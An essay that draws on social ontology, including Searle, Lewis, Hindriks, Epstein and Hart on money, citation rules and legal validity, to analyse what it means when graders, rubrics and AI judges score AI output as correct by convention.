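# Correctness by convention: how collective acceptance sets standards, and how AI is graded by them

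## Approval that makes a thing correct and approval that only reports it

A thing is correct by convention when it is correct because it meets a standard that a community accepts. A piece of paper is money, a legal citation is in proper form and a will is valid only because enough people, or officials they recognise, accept papers, citations and wills of that kind. In the narrow sense, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different one would also have worked. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what social things are and what makes them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) recounts that the Sophists of fifth-century Greece argued over whether justice, law and language come from nature or from custom, and that David Hume in 1740 extended the idea of convention to money, government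 and promises.

The question now matters in practice because developers train and test AI models on verdicts about their output, and they need to know what a favourable verdict means. Suppose a former law clerk asks an AI model for a letter to the judge she once worked for, who is retiring. The answer begins "Dear Judge Alvarez", recalls a case from their time together with its full legal citation, and closes with a sonnet. The greeting is right if it is how people in that setting address a judge. The citation is right if the case exists, with that name and date, and the format follows the manual that American lawyers use. The closing poem is a sonnet if it has the form that readers and poets expect of one, but whether it is a good present depends on whether Judge Alvarez likes it.

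A citation can have the correct form and still misidentify its source, which matters in court. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025) describes an attorney at Latham & Watkins who in April 2025 gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it only to format the citation. The chatbot returned a plausible-looking citation with the wrong title and authors, and she filed it. A checker who looked only at the form might well have passed it.

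### Three roles of approval

Approval can be evidence of a fact that would hold without it. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. When it accepts a proof, mathematicians have good reason to believe the proof is valid. If a bug lets a faulty step through, the proof is still faulty, even if a second checker with the same bug also accepts it.

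Judge Alvarez's liking for the sonnet, by contrast, makes the poem good for her, rather than being evidence of some further fact about whether it is. A task of this kind is a taste task. Adding up many people's likings still only measures what they like. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, analyses "popular" this way: something is popular in a context if and only if many people in that context like it. An authority therefore can't make a song popular by declaring it so.

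An authority can, however, make something money by declaring it so, and here approval has its third role, as the source of a standard. Hindriks puts the basic case as a biconditional:

*x* is F in context C if and only if group G in context C accepts *x* as F.

If F is "money" and *x* is shells, the formula describes a society without a central bank or a government, whose members settle among themselves what money is. In more complex societies the group delegates the decision, and *x* is F because a recognised authority declares it to be. Acceptance can also be indirect, when the group accepts a rule or an authority puts one in force, and *x* is F because it satisfies the rule. Most standards for grading a letter or a legal brief work this way, since nobody votes on individual citations. Collective acceptance is the shared attitude or practice behind all three cases, and a convention task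 is a task whose output is correct or incorrect by a standard that rests on collective acceptance.

The claim that approval constitutes correctness, rather than tracking it, is about which of the two explains the other. The standard illustration comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses to introduce Crispin Wright's work. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. Wright calls this a dispute about the "order of determination". Both men accept that approval and correctness match perfectly, so the match cannot settle the dispute. It helps to imagine the approval changing while the thing itself stays the same. A valid proof would still be valid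 if every mathematician rejected it, but shells stop being money in a society whose members no longer accept them as money.

Hindriks adds that some qualities depend on how people *would* respond, while others depend on how they actually do. On one common account, a stone that nobody has ever seen is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal light. But shells are not money in a place where nobody uses them as money, even if people there would happily do so if somebody proposed it. This distinction bears directly on grading, because someone who wants to know what is correct by convention has to find out what a community actually accepts, rather than reason about what sensible people would accept.

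### Five cases

Money is the simplest case. In a special issue of the journal Argumenta (2018), the philosopher John Searle gives the example of a $20 bill in his hand. It is a fact, not just his opinion, that this is a $20 bill, and anyone who denies it is wrong. Yet it is a $20 bill only because people accept or agree that it is. Searle calls this an institutional fact, one that holds only because an institution exists, and contrasts it with brute facts such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Claims about facts that depend on acceptance can therefore still be true or false, which is why it makes sense to grade by convention.

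Citation formats show how arbitrary an accepted standard can be. American lawyers follow the *Bluebook*, a manual that dates back to the 1920s. When the signal "e.g." appears with another signal, the comma before it is italicized and the comma after it is not, "for whatever reason", as Dahl and Martínez remark. Judge Richard Posner called the manual "560 pages of rubbish" and advised readers to burn it. Citations that follow it are still correct despite his criticism, because students, clerks, judges and other lawyers continue to use it.

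Officials also play a part in legal validity. A will is valid if it meets local formalities, commonly writing, a signature and witnesses, whatever the heirs think of it. Hindriks proposes that a US law is constitutional if and only if it does not conflict with the constitution and the Supreme Court has not, in normal conditions, declared it unconstitutional. Normal conditions require, among other things, that the judges considered the relevant information, took due care and accepted no bribes. In clear cases the constitution's text determines the answer and the Court's job is to reach it, but where the text leaves a matter indeterminate, the ruling itself settles it. The text has its force only because people accept it as the constitution.

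Etiquette and genre norms are looser. People learn polite forms of address, such as "Dear Judge Alvarez", from one another. No court rules on them, and etiquette books mostly record what their writers take the practice to be. Genre norms are the expectations that make a text a sonnet, an obituary or a laboratory report. Sonnets normally have fourteen lines, and laboratory reports have a methods section, but poets bend the form and readers often accept the result. An answer can be clearly wrong by these standards (a sonnet of nine lines, a condolence note that opens with a joke about the deceased), but many cases are borderline.

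### Rules that regulate and rules that create a status

Searle distinguishes two kinds of rules. A regulative rule governs something people could do without it. Americans drive on the right, and they would still drive if that rule disappeared, though more dangerously. A constitutive rule makes possible the thing it governs. Without the rules of chess, people could move pieces of wood around a board, but no one could castle or give check. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for the king but not for the knight. The idea predates Searle. In their introduction to the *Argumenta* issue, Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec trace it to a 1923 lecture in Lwów by the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski. They also mention that some later scholars have denied that constitutive rules exist.

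Regulative rules can rest on acceptance just as constitutive rules do, and driving on the right is as conventional as anything in chess. The two kinds of rule differ in what happens when someone breaks them. Searle, in 1965, counted etiquette as regulative because people deal with one another whether or not they observe it, and a rude greeting is still a greeting. By contrast, a counterfeit bill is not money, and a document that lacks the required witnesses may not be a will.

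Citation formats fall somewhere between the two. A lawyer who italicises the wrong comma has still cited the case. But Dahl and Martínez quote a court that had been unable to find an authority because of defective citations. It warned that it would in future disregard citations to case law without a pinpoint, the reference to the exact page. A grader who takes off one point for every slip will miss the difference between an error that leaves a citation valid and one that leads the court to disregard it.

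### How graders score AI output

A grader is a human rater, a program, or an AI model that scores an AI's output. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces receives a number called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to give answers with higher rewards.

The rewards come from several sources. In the method that dominated early work, according to *RubricHub* (2026), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and use its predictions to train the original model. For mathematics and code, a program can score answers by comparing a result with the known solution or by running tests. This requires a clear ground truth, which a retirement letter as a whole does not have. For open-ended tasks,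 developers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one at a time.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe a common way to score answers against a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something wanted and negative for something unwanted. The judge returns 1 for each criterion the answer fits and 0 for each it does not. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer fits, divided by the sum of all positive weights. A rubric for the clerk's letter might give 5 for citing a real case, 3 for *Bluebook* form and −2 for an over-familiar greeting. A letter that cites a real case in the wrong format and opens with "Hey Judge" earns (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375.

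That single number combines verdicts of different kinds. Whether the case exists is an independent fact. Form and greeting are matters of convention, and if the rubric also scored how moving a poem was, that would be largely a matter of taste. These kinds are even harder to separate in human comparisons. A rater may prefer one letter because its citation is real, because its greeting follows usage, or because she enjoys sonnets, and the reward model receives the same mark in each case. But each kind of bad verdict needs a different remedy. To correct a mistake about the case, the developer needs to search the court records, and to correct one about the greeting, the developer needs raters who know how people write to judges. For the poem, the developer needs Judge Alvarez's own opinion, which a rater's expertise can't replace.

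Plesner and colleagues place an "oracle" above all human and AI judges. This is an ideal verifier that returns the true verdict on every criterion, and nobody can build it. To test how far agreement with a good stand-in can guide training, they trained small language models on medical, legal and financial tasks under a range of AI judges, and measured how often each judge agreed with three leading models that served as references. Higher agreement did not reliably identify the best judge to train with. On one set of medical tasks, a trainee scored 0.37 under a judge that agreed more closely with the references and 0.46 under one that agreed less, although very weak judges could seriously harm training. Since the same three reference models also graded the trainees, a bias common to all three could have gone unnoticed. Plesner and colleagues state explicitly that agreement with a reference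 judge does not establish correctness. Convention tasks call for further caution, because the oracle would have to know what some community accepts, and a panel of models can agree with one another and be wrong about that.

### What one rater's verdict can do

When one rater approves an output, she reports that it meets a standard others set together. Her approval does not make the output correct by convention, and her report can be false. Hindriks explains why with the example of money. I may believe that shells are money because I assume that the people around me treat them as money, but if they do not, my belief is mistaken. In grading, the relevant people are the reference community, those whose acceptance fixes the standard for the task. A rater may belong to that community, in which case her own habits as a writer and reader of briefs help in a small way to maintain the standard, but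 her tick on a grading form does not.

An expert's approval is stronger evidence of correctness than a novice's, but it doesn't make a thing correct. To grade AI models on *Bluebook* form, Dahl and Martínez compared each answer with an answer key, character by character and including typeface. They drew the key for the academic half of their benchmark from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*, whose editors are about as well trained in the manual as anyone. Dahl and Martínez still checked those footnotes against the rules and corrected a small number, which they would have had no reason to do if the editors' approval were enough to make a footnote correct.

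Some people can settle a matter by their verdict alone. Hindriks considers a game in which a goal is scored if and only if the referee calls it. A bribed referee who calls a goal she does not believe in still changes the score. If someone rating AI answers is bribed to pass a misformatted legal citation, the recorded rating changes, but any lawyer who checks the manual can see that the citation is still wrong. The referee has her power because enough people accept her as the referee, whereas lawyers have not given raters such power over citations.

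## How collective acceptance creates a standard

A referee's call changes the score because enough people accept her as the referee, but philosophers disagree about what that acceptance consists of. John Searle takes it to be an attitude that the members of a group share. David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* is the starting point for most later writers, took it to be a pattern of behaviour sustained by people's expectations. A third camp thinks incentives alone explain it. The difference hardly matters in ordinary cases, since people who regard dollars as money also spend them, and would lose out if they refused them. But when attitudes, behaviour and incentives diverge, a grader who wants to know what a community accepts has to decide whether to ask people what they think, watch what they do, or find out what happens to those who do otherwise.

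### Searle on money

Larue (2022) explains in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* that Searle starts from collective intentionality, the capacity to intend or believe something together with others. Two friends on a walk may make the same movements as two strangers who are side by side only because both are going to the station, but each friend means her steps as her part in a shared walk. Searle thinks that people who treat paper as money are like the friends. Larue complains that Searle never makes clear how, in practice, a group comes to recognise something collectively. The complaint is fair, and anyone trying to establish whether lawyers accept a citation rule would need to know how this happens.

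Next, the group assigns a function. Searle denies that anything has a function in nature. The heart pumps blood, but people call pumping its function only because they value life. A hammer also gets its function from people, though it does the job because of its shape and weight. Some objects can't do their job through their physical properties. *What is Money?* (Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, 2011), a critique of Searle, retells his example of a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps the neighbours out because it is hard to climb. Over time it wears down to a line of stones that anyone could step over, yet the neighbours still stay out because they recognise the line as a boundary. The stones now have what Searle calls a status function, which an object can perform only because people collectively give it a status.

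Constitutive rules determine which things get the status. Under one such rule, a piece of paper with certain features (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Such facts are interconnected, since there could be no dollar bills without a Treasury, a Federal Reserve and a country. Similarly, among American lawyers, the citation "347 U.S. 483" counts as a reference to page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports, where *Brown v. Board of Education* begins. This depends on there being a Supreme Court and an official series of its decisions.

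The status comes with rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. Someone who holds a dollar bill can buy things with it, settle her debts and pay her taxes. Searle thinks these powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. For example, some people keep promises they would rather break, and some drivers observe the speed limit when no police are around.

In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle added that people create all institutional facts, apart from language itself, by declaration. A declaration is a speech act that makes something so by representing it as so, as when a chair says "The meeting is adjourned." The claim fits banknotes and court rulings well. It fits shells badly, because nobody need ever have declared them to be money. Searle therefore includes cases in which people represent a thing as having a status without uttering any formula.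 That rescues the claim but leaves it close to one he had already made, that a status exists only if people can represent it. (A dog looking at a dollar bill, as Larue puts it, sees the paper and the ink but not the money.)

The formula also has trouble with bank balances. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out to Searle that most money involves no paper or metal for the "X" to refer to. Smit and colleagues calculated that notes and coins made up only 10.2% of the broader US money stock in March 2010. Searle conceded the point and replied that the powers matter, since having a thousand dollars means being able to buy and pay with them. Larue thinks Searle conceded too quickly, because bank records sit on physical servers and money disappears when every record of it does, as many people's bitcoins did when the MtGox exchange crashed. Searle's concession still helps explain standards of correctness,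 because a citation rule is not an object either. A profession that accepts one changes what its members may do and what they can demand of each other.

### Accepting something as a group

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela says more than Searle about what it takes for a group to accept something. In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, he analyses acceptance as the members coming to hold a "we-attitude", which may be a kind of intention or a kind of belief. In the standard case they hold this attitude in the "we-mode", which means that each person holds it as a member of the group and for the group, and that they are committed to it together.

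If every editor of a law journal happens to dislike long footnotes, their tastes merely coincide, and an editor who changes her mind owes nobody an explanation. If the editors adopt a limit on footnotes as the journal's rule, she can still change her mind about footnotes, but the others can object if she ignores the limit. Tuomela's condition is demanding, and etiquette probably does not always involve the we-mode, since many people who write "Dear Judge" have never committed themselves to anything with anyone.

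Searle treats a dollar bill and the piece of paper as one object that people can describe in two ways. In *Social Objects, Response-Dependence, and Realism* (2020), Asya Passinsky argues instead that matter constitutes social objects, much as clay constitutes a statue, but that these objects also depend on how people respond to them. This helps explain why borders and banknotes can seem imaginary even though people bump into fences and carry banknotes in their wallets. The response she means is acceptance rather than belief, because people can decide to accept shells as money but can't simply decide to believe that shells are money. A lawyer can likewise accept a comma rule that she believes is absurd. Passinsky also allows for several ways of creating social objects, and in *Norm and Object* (2021) she mentions agreement and decree as well as declaration.

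### Lewis on convention

Lewis did without group attitudes. He used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and he began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

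1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is a second regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

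Driving on the right meets these conditions. The fourth requires each driver to want to keep right when the others do, and also to want the last stray driver to keep right, as she surely does. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everyone does them, because people have no alternative.

A small game shows how a convention can keep people making a poor choice. Ana and Ben are lawyers who share a file of cases. They can write citations in an old format or a new one. The new format is quicker and causes fewer mistakes, but they can search the file only if both use the same format. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

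| | Ben uses the new format | Ben uses the old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses the new format** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana uses the old format** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the old format. If either switches alone, that person's payoff drops from 1 to 0. If both use the new format, whoever switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing course alone, and a strict one if anyone who changed alone would do worse. Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria. Ana and Ben may both know that the new format would double their payoffs and still stay with the old one, because each has to guess what the other will do. If Ana thinks Ben will switch with probability *p*, she can expect 2*p* from switching and 1 − *p* from staying, so she should switch only if *p* is above one third. Two colleagues can talk and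 agree to switch together, but in a large profession enough people have to switch before the rest find it worth following them.

The old format also satisfies Lewis's definition, with the new format as the alternative that the fifth condition requires. The definition doesn't require a convention to be as good as its alternatives, so a grader who marks down an answer for using a clearer format may be applying the convention correctly.

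If anyone can read the old format, however, a lawyer who uses it gets 1 whatever her colleague does, while a lone user of the new format still gets 0. The game now has the structure of Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is still stable for both lawyers to use the old format, but this is no longer a convention in Lewis's sense, because a lawyer who uses the old format doesn't care what her colleague does. Seumas Miller objects that hunting stag together looks like a convention, yet Lewis has to deny that it is one, because hunting hare doesn't qualify as the alternative his definition requires.

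Other critics think Lewis is wrong to say that a convention exists only if most people follow it. Margaret Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although hardly anybody sends them any more. Lewis must say the convention no longer exists, but Gilbert thinks it does, because conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Lewis had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that once people expect and want each other to follow a regularity, they will tend to reproach anyone who departs from it, so conventions tend to become norms. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, since rational people could in principle follow a Lewis convention without regarding it as a norm.

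Tyler Burge objects that Lewis expects people to know too much. He describes an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know that another language would have served them, but their language is still conventional. Burge's point seems right for many genre norms too. A student who has only read laboratory reports with a methods section may not suspect that scientists could have arranged them differently. Similarly, a rater who thinks of a form as natural can still be reporting a convention.

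### Rules in equilibrium

Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks try to unite Searle's rules with Lewis's games. Their main tool is the correlated equilibrium, in which people make their actions depend on a signal they can all observe, such as a traffic light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 from meeting at her own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. If each chooses at random, independently of the other, their expected payoff in equilibrium is only 2/3 each, because they often end up in different places. If both watch the same coin, going to one restaurant on heads and the other on tails, the expected payoff rises to 3/2 each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin as long as the other follows it.

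*A unified social ontology* (Guala and Hindriks, 2015) shows that each person in such an equilibrium follows a regulative rule of the form "if X then do Y". Its companion paper, *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2015), describes institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do.

Guala and Hindriks argue that constitutive rules add nothing essential. Larue gives a version of their example, in which two neighbours divide land along a river. Under one rule, land north of the river is my property. Under another, I may use whatever is my property. Together they imply that I may use the land north of the river, a rule that doesn't need the word "property". The word is still convenient. If a legal system recognises three ways of acquiring land and attaches four rights to owning it, lawyers with the word "property"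 need seven rules, three for acquiring land and four for the rights. Without the word they need twelve, one for each combination of a way of acquiring land and a right. In Guala and Hindriks' view, people introduce such terms for "economy of thought" and could create social reality without them.

Searle rejected the reduction in a reply, *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), arguing that only constitutive rules can explain institutions. Larue attributes three main points to him. First, equilibria are not sufficient for an institution, because people who row a boat in time are coordinating without creating one. Second, equilibria are not necessary, because the federal government simply created and enforces many American property rights. Third, the example of the neighbours by the river presupposes the institution it should explain, because the neighbours already know what property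 is and are only deciding where it ends.

Larue sides with Searle and proposes a test. A rule is regulative if people would still regard the institution as the same one after the rule changed, and constitutive if they would not. Moving a property boundary from a river to a road leaves the institution of property the same, but if owning land no longer gave anyone the right to use it, "property" would mean something else. By this test, the *Bluebook*'s rule about italic commas is regulative, and the requirement that a citation identify its source is constitutive.

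The reduction makes little difference to an individual verdict. Suppose a court considers any authority that a lawyer has properly cited, and a citation is proper when it has certain features. Then a citation with those features gets the authority considered, whether or not anyone uses the word "proper". The theories differ more over why the rule persists. Hindriks and Guala can explain why people would abandon a rule that no longer helps them coordinate, while Searle can more easily explain why people feel bound by a rule when they would lose nothing by breaking it.

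### Money without a shared intention

The Austrian economist Carl Menger described in 1892 how money could arise without anyone planning it. A farmer who wants to trade hens for shoes may not find a shoemaker who wants hens. She is better off trading the hens for something more people want, such as silver, and trading that for shoes. Others notice that this works, and each person who accepts silver gives the next a better reason to accept it. The farmer and the shoemaker never need a shared intention. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, treats this as a counter-example to Searle's claim that every institutional fact involves collective intentionality. But she also argues that Menger, because he starts from self-interest, cannot explain the rights and duties that come with money. His story shows why a creditor would gladly take silver, but not why she has to accept it as payment.

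Smit and colleagues agree with Menger and generalise his approach. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with "a person has an incentive to act in a certain way towards X". On this account, a traffic light is a physical object at which drivers have an incentive to stop on red, and a border is a line that people have an incentive not to cross. Two castaways who quarrel can divide their island by each threatening to beat up the other if he comes across. If the threats are credible, there is a border, even though each man thinks only in terms of "I" and "you".

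Smit and colleagues begin their account of money on another island, where Alex, Bob and Carol barter. There are cigarettes, but nobody smokes. Alex announces that he will always accept cigarettes in exchange for goods, and makes himself a fine cigarette case to show that he means it. Bob and Carol now have a reason to accept cigarettes from each other, since they can pass them on to Alex, and this gives Alex more reason to keep accepting them. In a later variant, Alex issues paper notes called Lex and demands 50 of them from everyone each year, threatening anyone who doesn't pay with a lash of a cane. People want the notes to avoid the lash, so they begin to trade in them. If Alex dies, the trade can continue, because by then everyone wants the notes for what others will give in exchange. On Smit and colleagues' account, a government can't turn its paper into money just by declaring it so.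 It succeeds by demanding taxes in the new currency, paying salaries in it or punishing those who refuse it.

Larue objects that this presupposes what it should explain, because a traffic light's physical features alone can't give anyone an incentive, and Smit and colleagues never say where the incentive comes from. This is too harsh, since they trace incentives to threats, laws, customs and moral beliefs, and their island stories explain the incentives fully. The objection is stronger for a modern state, where the threats come from courts and police, which are themselves institutions. Smit and colleagues believe they can analyse these in the same way, but they don't do so in this paper. Larue also finds it odd to describe a collective hunt as separate people each responding to what the others do. This second objection appeals to how hunting together feels, and it is unlikely to persuade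 anyone who doubts that joint intentions are needed.

A different objection applies to any account that identifies money purely by what it does. Guala has argued, in a passage Larue quotes, that what counts as money depends on which things "perform money-like functions", and not merely on what people accept as money. But suppose a farmer exchanges a hen for a knife. This is barter if she wants the knife to cut bread, but if she wants it only to pass on to somebody else, the knife is serving as money, or something close to it. An observer who recorded only the movements of hens and knives could not tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies in why the farmer wanted the knife.

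This doesn't require Searle's collective intention, because the farmer's purpose may be entirely her own. Smit and colleagues can accept the point, since they define money as something people acquire to exchange rather than consume, and they say that talk of incentives makes sense only for creatures with beliefs and desires. The objection counts against a theory of money that mentions only behaviour, but it doesn't settle how much of the relevant thinking people have to do together.

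### Is money itself a convention?

Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, thinks that much of this debate fails to distinguish money in general from particular currencies and from individual notes and coins. Currencies are highly conventional. The Dutch once had a 2.5-guilder coin and a 25-guilder note, but the euro has neither denomination. Money in general is different, he argues, because nothing could be money without certain powers, such as the power to pay for things. People can therefore use "X counts as Y in C" to identify which objects are money, but not to explain what money is, and Lewis's definition suits currencies better than money in general.

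Mäki also doubts that acceptance alone keeps money in existence. People can lose faith in a currency, but it is hard to imagine them ceasing to believe in money while everything else stays the same, because contracts, debts, taxes and banks all depend on it. He also warns against defining "acceptance" too strictly or too loosely. If accepting money required a correct idea of what money is, hardly anyone would accept it. If it required only going along with the practice, it would be trivially true that money ends when acceptance does. The relevant kind of acceptance lies somewhere in between, but Mäki doesn't say exactly where.

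Lewis's defenders might answer the first argument by saying that barter could perhaps serve as the alternative to money, since the alternative Lewis requires need not be equally good, as Ana and Ben's old and new formats show. If all but one member of a society bartered, the last one might well prefer to barter too. Mäki's point about the surrounding system is harder to answer, and it also applies to citations. The *Bluebook* could have placed its commas differently, but courts that follow precedent need some way to refer to earlier decisions, and lawyers could not give that up without changing much else about how courts work. A grader who calls legal citation as a whole arbitrary overlooks this.

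### When attitudes, behaviour and incentives come apart

Although their formulas differ, the rival theorists can all grant that there would be no money without creatures who have beliefs and desires, that a different currency could have done the job, and that one person's opinion does not make shells into money. Even Alex, who starts a currency by himself, succeeds only if Bob and Carol respond. None of the theorists needs to claim that the resulting standards are good. When a community's attitudes, habits and penalties all support the same standard, a grader can use whichever is easiest to observe.

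In the studies reported in *Money on My Mind* (2025), participants reliably classified shells and cigarettes as money only when these worked as currency in the society in question. But when an object had been made to be currency, many participants still called it money after it stopped working as currency. Most answers were either full endorsement or full rejection. Participants who disagreed about whether an old banknote is money may still have agreed about whether a shop would take it. They may have understood the question differently, with some considering what the note was made to be and others what it can buy now. Lawyers asked whether a citation is "correct" could also interpret the question differently, so it would be better to ask them whether a court would accept it or whether a colleague would change it.

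Suppose a developer wants to know whether a brief must give the exact page for every case it cites. Nearly all the lawyers she asks say it must, but a third of the briefs she samples leave some page numbers out. One court in the area disregards citations without page numbers, and the others accept them. Tuomela would give the lawyers' answers considerable weight if they express a shared commitment rather than each lawyer's own opinion. The practice hardly meets Lewis's definition of a convention, since the exceptions are far from occasional. For Smit and colleagues, the answer depends on what people stand to lose, so it differs from court to court.

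The developer can choose sensibly without settling the metaphysics. If the model will draft briefs for the strict court, she should require page numbers, because a client could lose an argument without them. If she wants it to write as lawyers think they should, she should require them everywhere. She should allow some omissions only if she wants it to imitate ordinary practice. A model that learns from a large sample of filed briefs will tend towards ordinary practice unless somebody corrects it, because the sample includes the omissions but not what the lawyers responsible would say about them.

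## How an accepted standard makes a single case right or wrong

Suppose the developer follows the strict court, which requires an exact page for every case a lawyer cites. She can grade a brief by checking for the page numbers, without asking the judges what they think of it. The rule is in force because the judges accept it, but whether the brief complies depends on the page numbers in its citations. She could be right about the rule and wrong about whether the brief complies, or the other way round.

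### Putting a rule in force and satisfying it

Epstein (2013), in *Social Objects Without Intentions*, calls the two relations grounding and anchoring. His example is a particular dollar bill. Under Searle's simplified rule, a bill is a dollar in the United States if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it. Epstein calls the fact that the Bureau issued this bill the ground. A ground makes a single case satisfy a rule already in force. According to Searle, this is the rule for dollars, rather than some other, because people in the United States collectively accept it. Epstein calls their acceptance the anchor, which puts the rule in force in their community.

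A particular bill can be a dollar even if nobody has any attitude toward it. If the Bureau sends new bills to a bank and one slips behind a shelf before anybody looks at it, it is still a dollar. A forged bill isn't a dollar, even if everyone who handles it accepts it and no shop or bank ever detects the forgery, because the Bureau did not issue it. If investigators traced it years later, they would say that it had been counterfeit all along. Epstein says that Tuomela's slogan, that what is money "is not money unless it is taken to be money", is straightforwardly false as a claim about individual cases.

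Whether a bill is a dollar depends on where it came from, so the forged bill is not a dollar, even though it does everything a real one does until somebody detects it. Someone who defines money by what it does may still have a reason to say that the forged bill served as money.

Epstein accepts that grounds can involve someone's state of mind. Somebody presumably has to intend something, such as to start the press, for the Bureau to issue a bill, and a killing is murder only if the killer had a certain kind of intention. But in the many societies that used cowrie shells as money, a shell only had to come from the snail *Cypraea moneta* to count. Epstein imagines a nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter who maps the uncollected money on the sea floor. She dreams of a planet made entirely of cowrie shells, where she is rich although nobody else is there to accept them.

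The treasure hunter is applying her own community's rule to shells in another place, which anybody can do once a rule is in force. This is consistent with the point that shells are not money where nobody uses them as money. An editor could likewise check a footnote from 1850 against the current *Bluebook* and find a dozen faults, though its author broke no rule of his time. A grader needs to know whose rule she is applying before she calls an output wrong.

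### From a by-law to what officials accept

Legal philosophers had worked out a similar structure earlier. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that every developed legal system rests on a rule of recognition, which its officials use to identify all its other rules. In passages that Kramer collects in *In Defense of Hart*, Hart explains that this rule specifies features that mark something as a rule of the system, and that to call a rule valid is to say it passes all the tests set by the rule of recognition. In Hart's formulation, the main test in Britain is that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

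Suppose a town council bans vehicles from a park, and a driver asks why he should pay the fine. The council made the by-law under a statute that lets councils regulate parks, and it followed the statute's procedure. The statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. If the driver asks why Parliament's enactments are law, another statute can't settle the question, because its own authority would depend on the answer. The only answer is that judges and other officials accept and use the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. In his chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart writes that this situation deserves, "if anything does", to be called the foundations of a legal system.

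In Epstein's terms, the officials' acceptance anchors the rule of recognition, and the council's use of its statutory power grounds the validity of the by-law. No official needs to have accepted this by-law, or even heard of it. Hart held that a law can remain valid even if people widely disobey it and go unpunished, unless the system has a rule that laws lapse through disuse.

A by-law can be invalid even if everyone obeys it. A House of Lords judgment on BAILII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute, concerns a by-law that was wider than its parent Act allowed. A narrower one would have been within the law-maker's powers and still covered the same defendant. According to the judgment, when someone challenges such a by-law, the court's only function is to decide whether the law-maker validly exercised its limited power. The court does not consider how many people believed the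 by-law was valid.

### A ruling that is final and wrong

A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this indeterminacy at the edges of a rule its open texture. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of circumstances. They also haven't decided in advance how much peace in the park they would give up to let children enjoy their toys. An official therefore has to choose when such a case comes up.

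Some legal theorists, the rule-sceptics, went further and argued that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the same book, Hart answers them with an example from games.

Players can keep score without a scorer by applying the scoring rule as best they can. Suppose they then appoint a scorer and agree that his rulings are final. When a player now says that her side is ahead, she is still applying the scoring rule. If the scorer disagrees, her statement has no effect on the result. But Hart thinks it would be absurd to say that she had tried to predict the scorer's ruling and failed. The scorer is applying the same rule as she is, but his application is official.

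Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A player who talks about the score in this game can only be predicting what the scorer will say. The scorer can't make a mistake, because his rulings don't have to meet any standard. An ordinary game also has a rule that the scorer's rulings are final, but he is still supposed to apply the scoring rule, so a final ruling can be wrong.

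The argument works only if the scoring rule has a core of clear cases. Hart admits that the scorer must use discretion in borderline cases, but in clear ones the rule is a standard for both players and scorer. Players can also tolerate some plainly wrong rulings, which count towards the result as much as correct ones. If such rulings become frequent, or the scorer repudiates the rule, the players must either stop accepting his rulings or admit that they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion".

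Hart thinks the same is true of courts, although their rulings matter more than a scorer's because later courts treat them as precedents. If judges together ignored Acts of Parliament for long enough, and others accepted this, the legal system would have changed. But the fact that this could happen doesn't show that the law is already whatever judges say, any more than the fact that everyone could break their promises shows that promises don't bind anyone now.

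Baseball has an official scorer who rules on questions of judgment. Under the rule reproduced in Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the scorer makes a preliminary call and has 24 hours after the game to revise it or make it final. A player or club can then ask the Chief Baseball Officer to review the final call. If the scorer's word were the only standard, the reviewer would seem to have nothing to check the call against.

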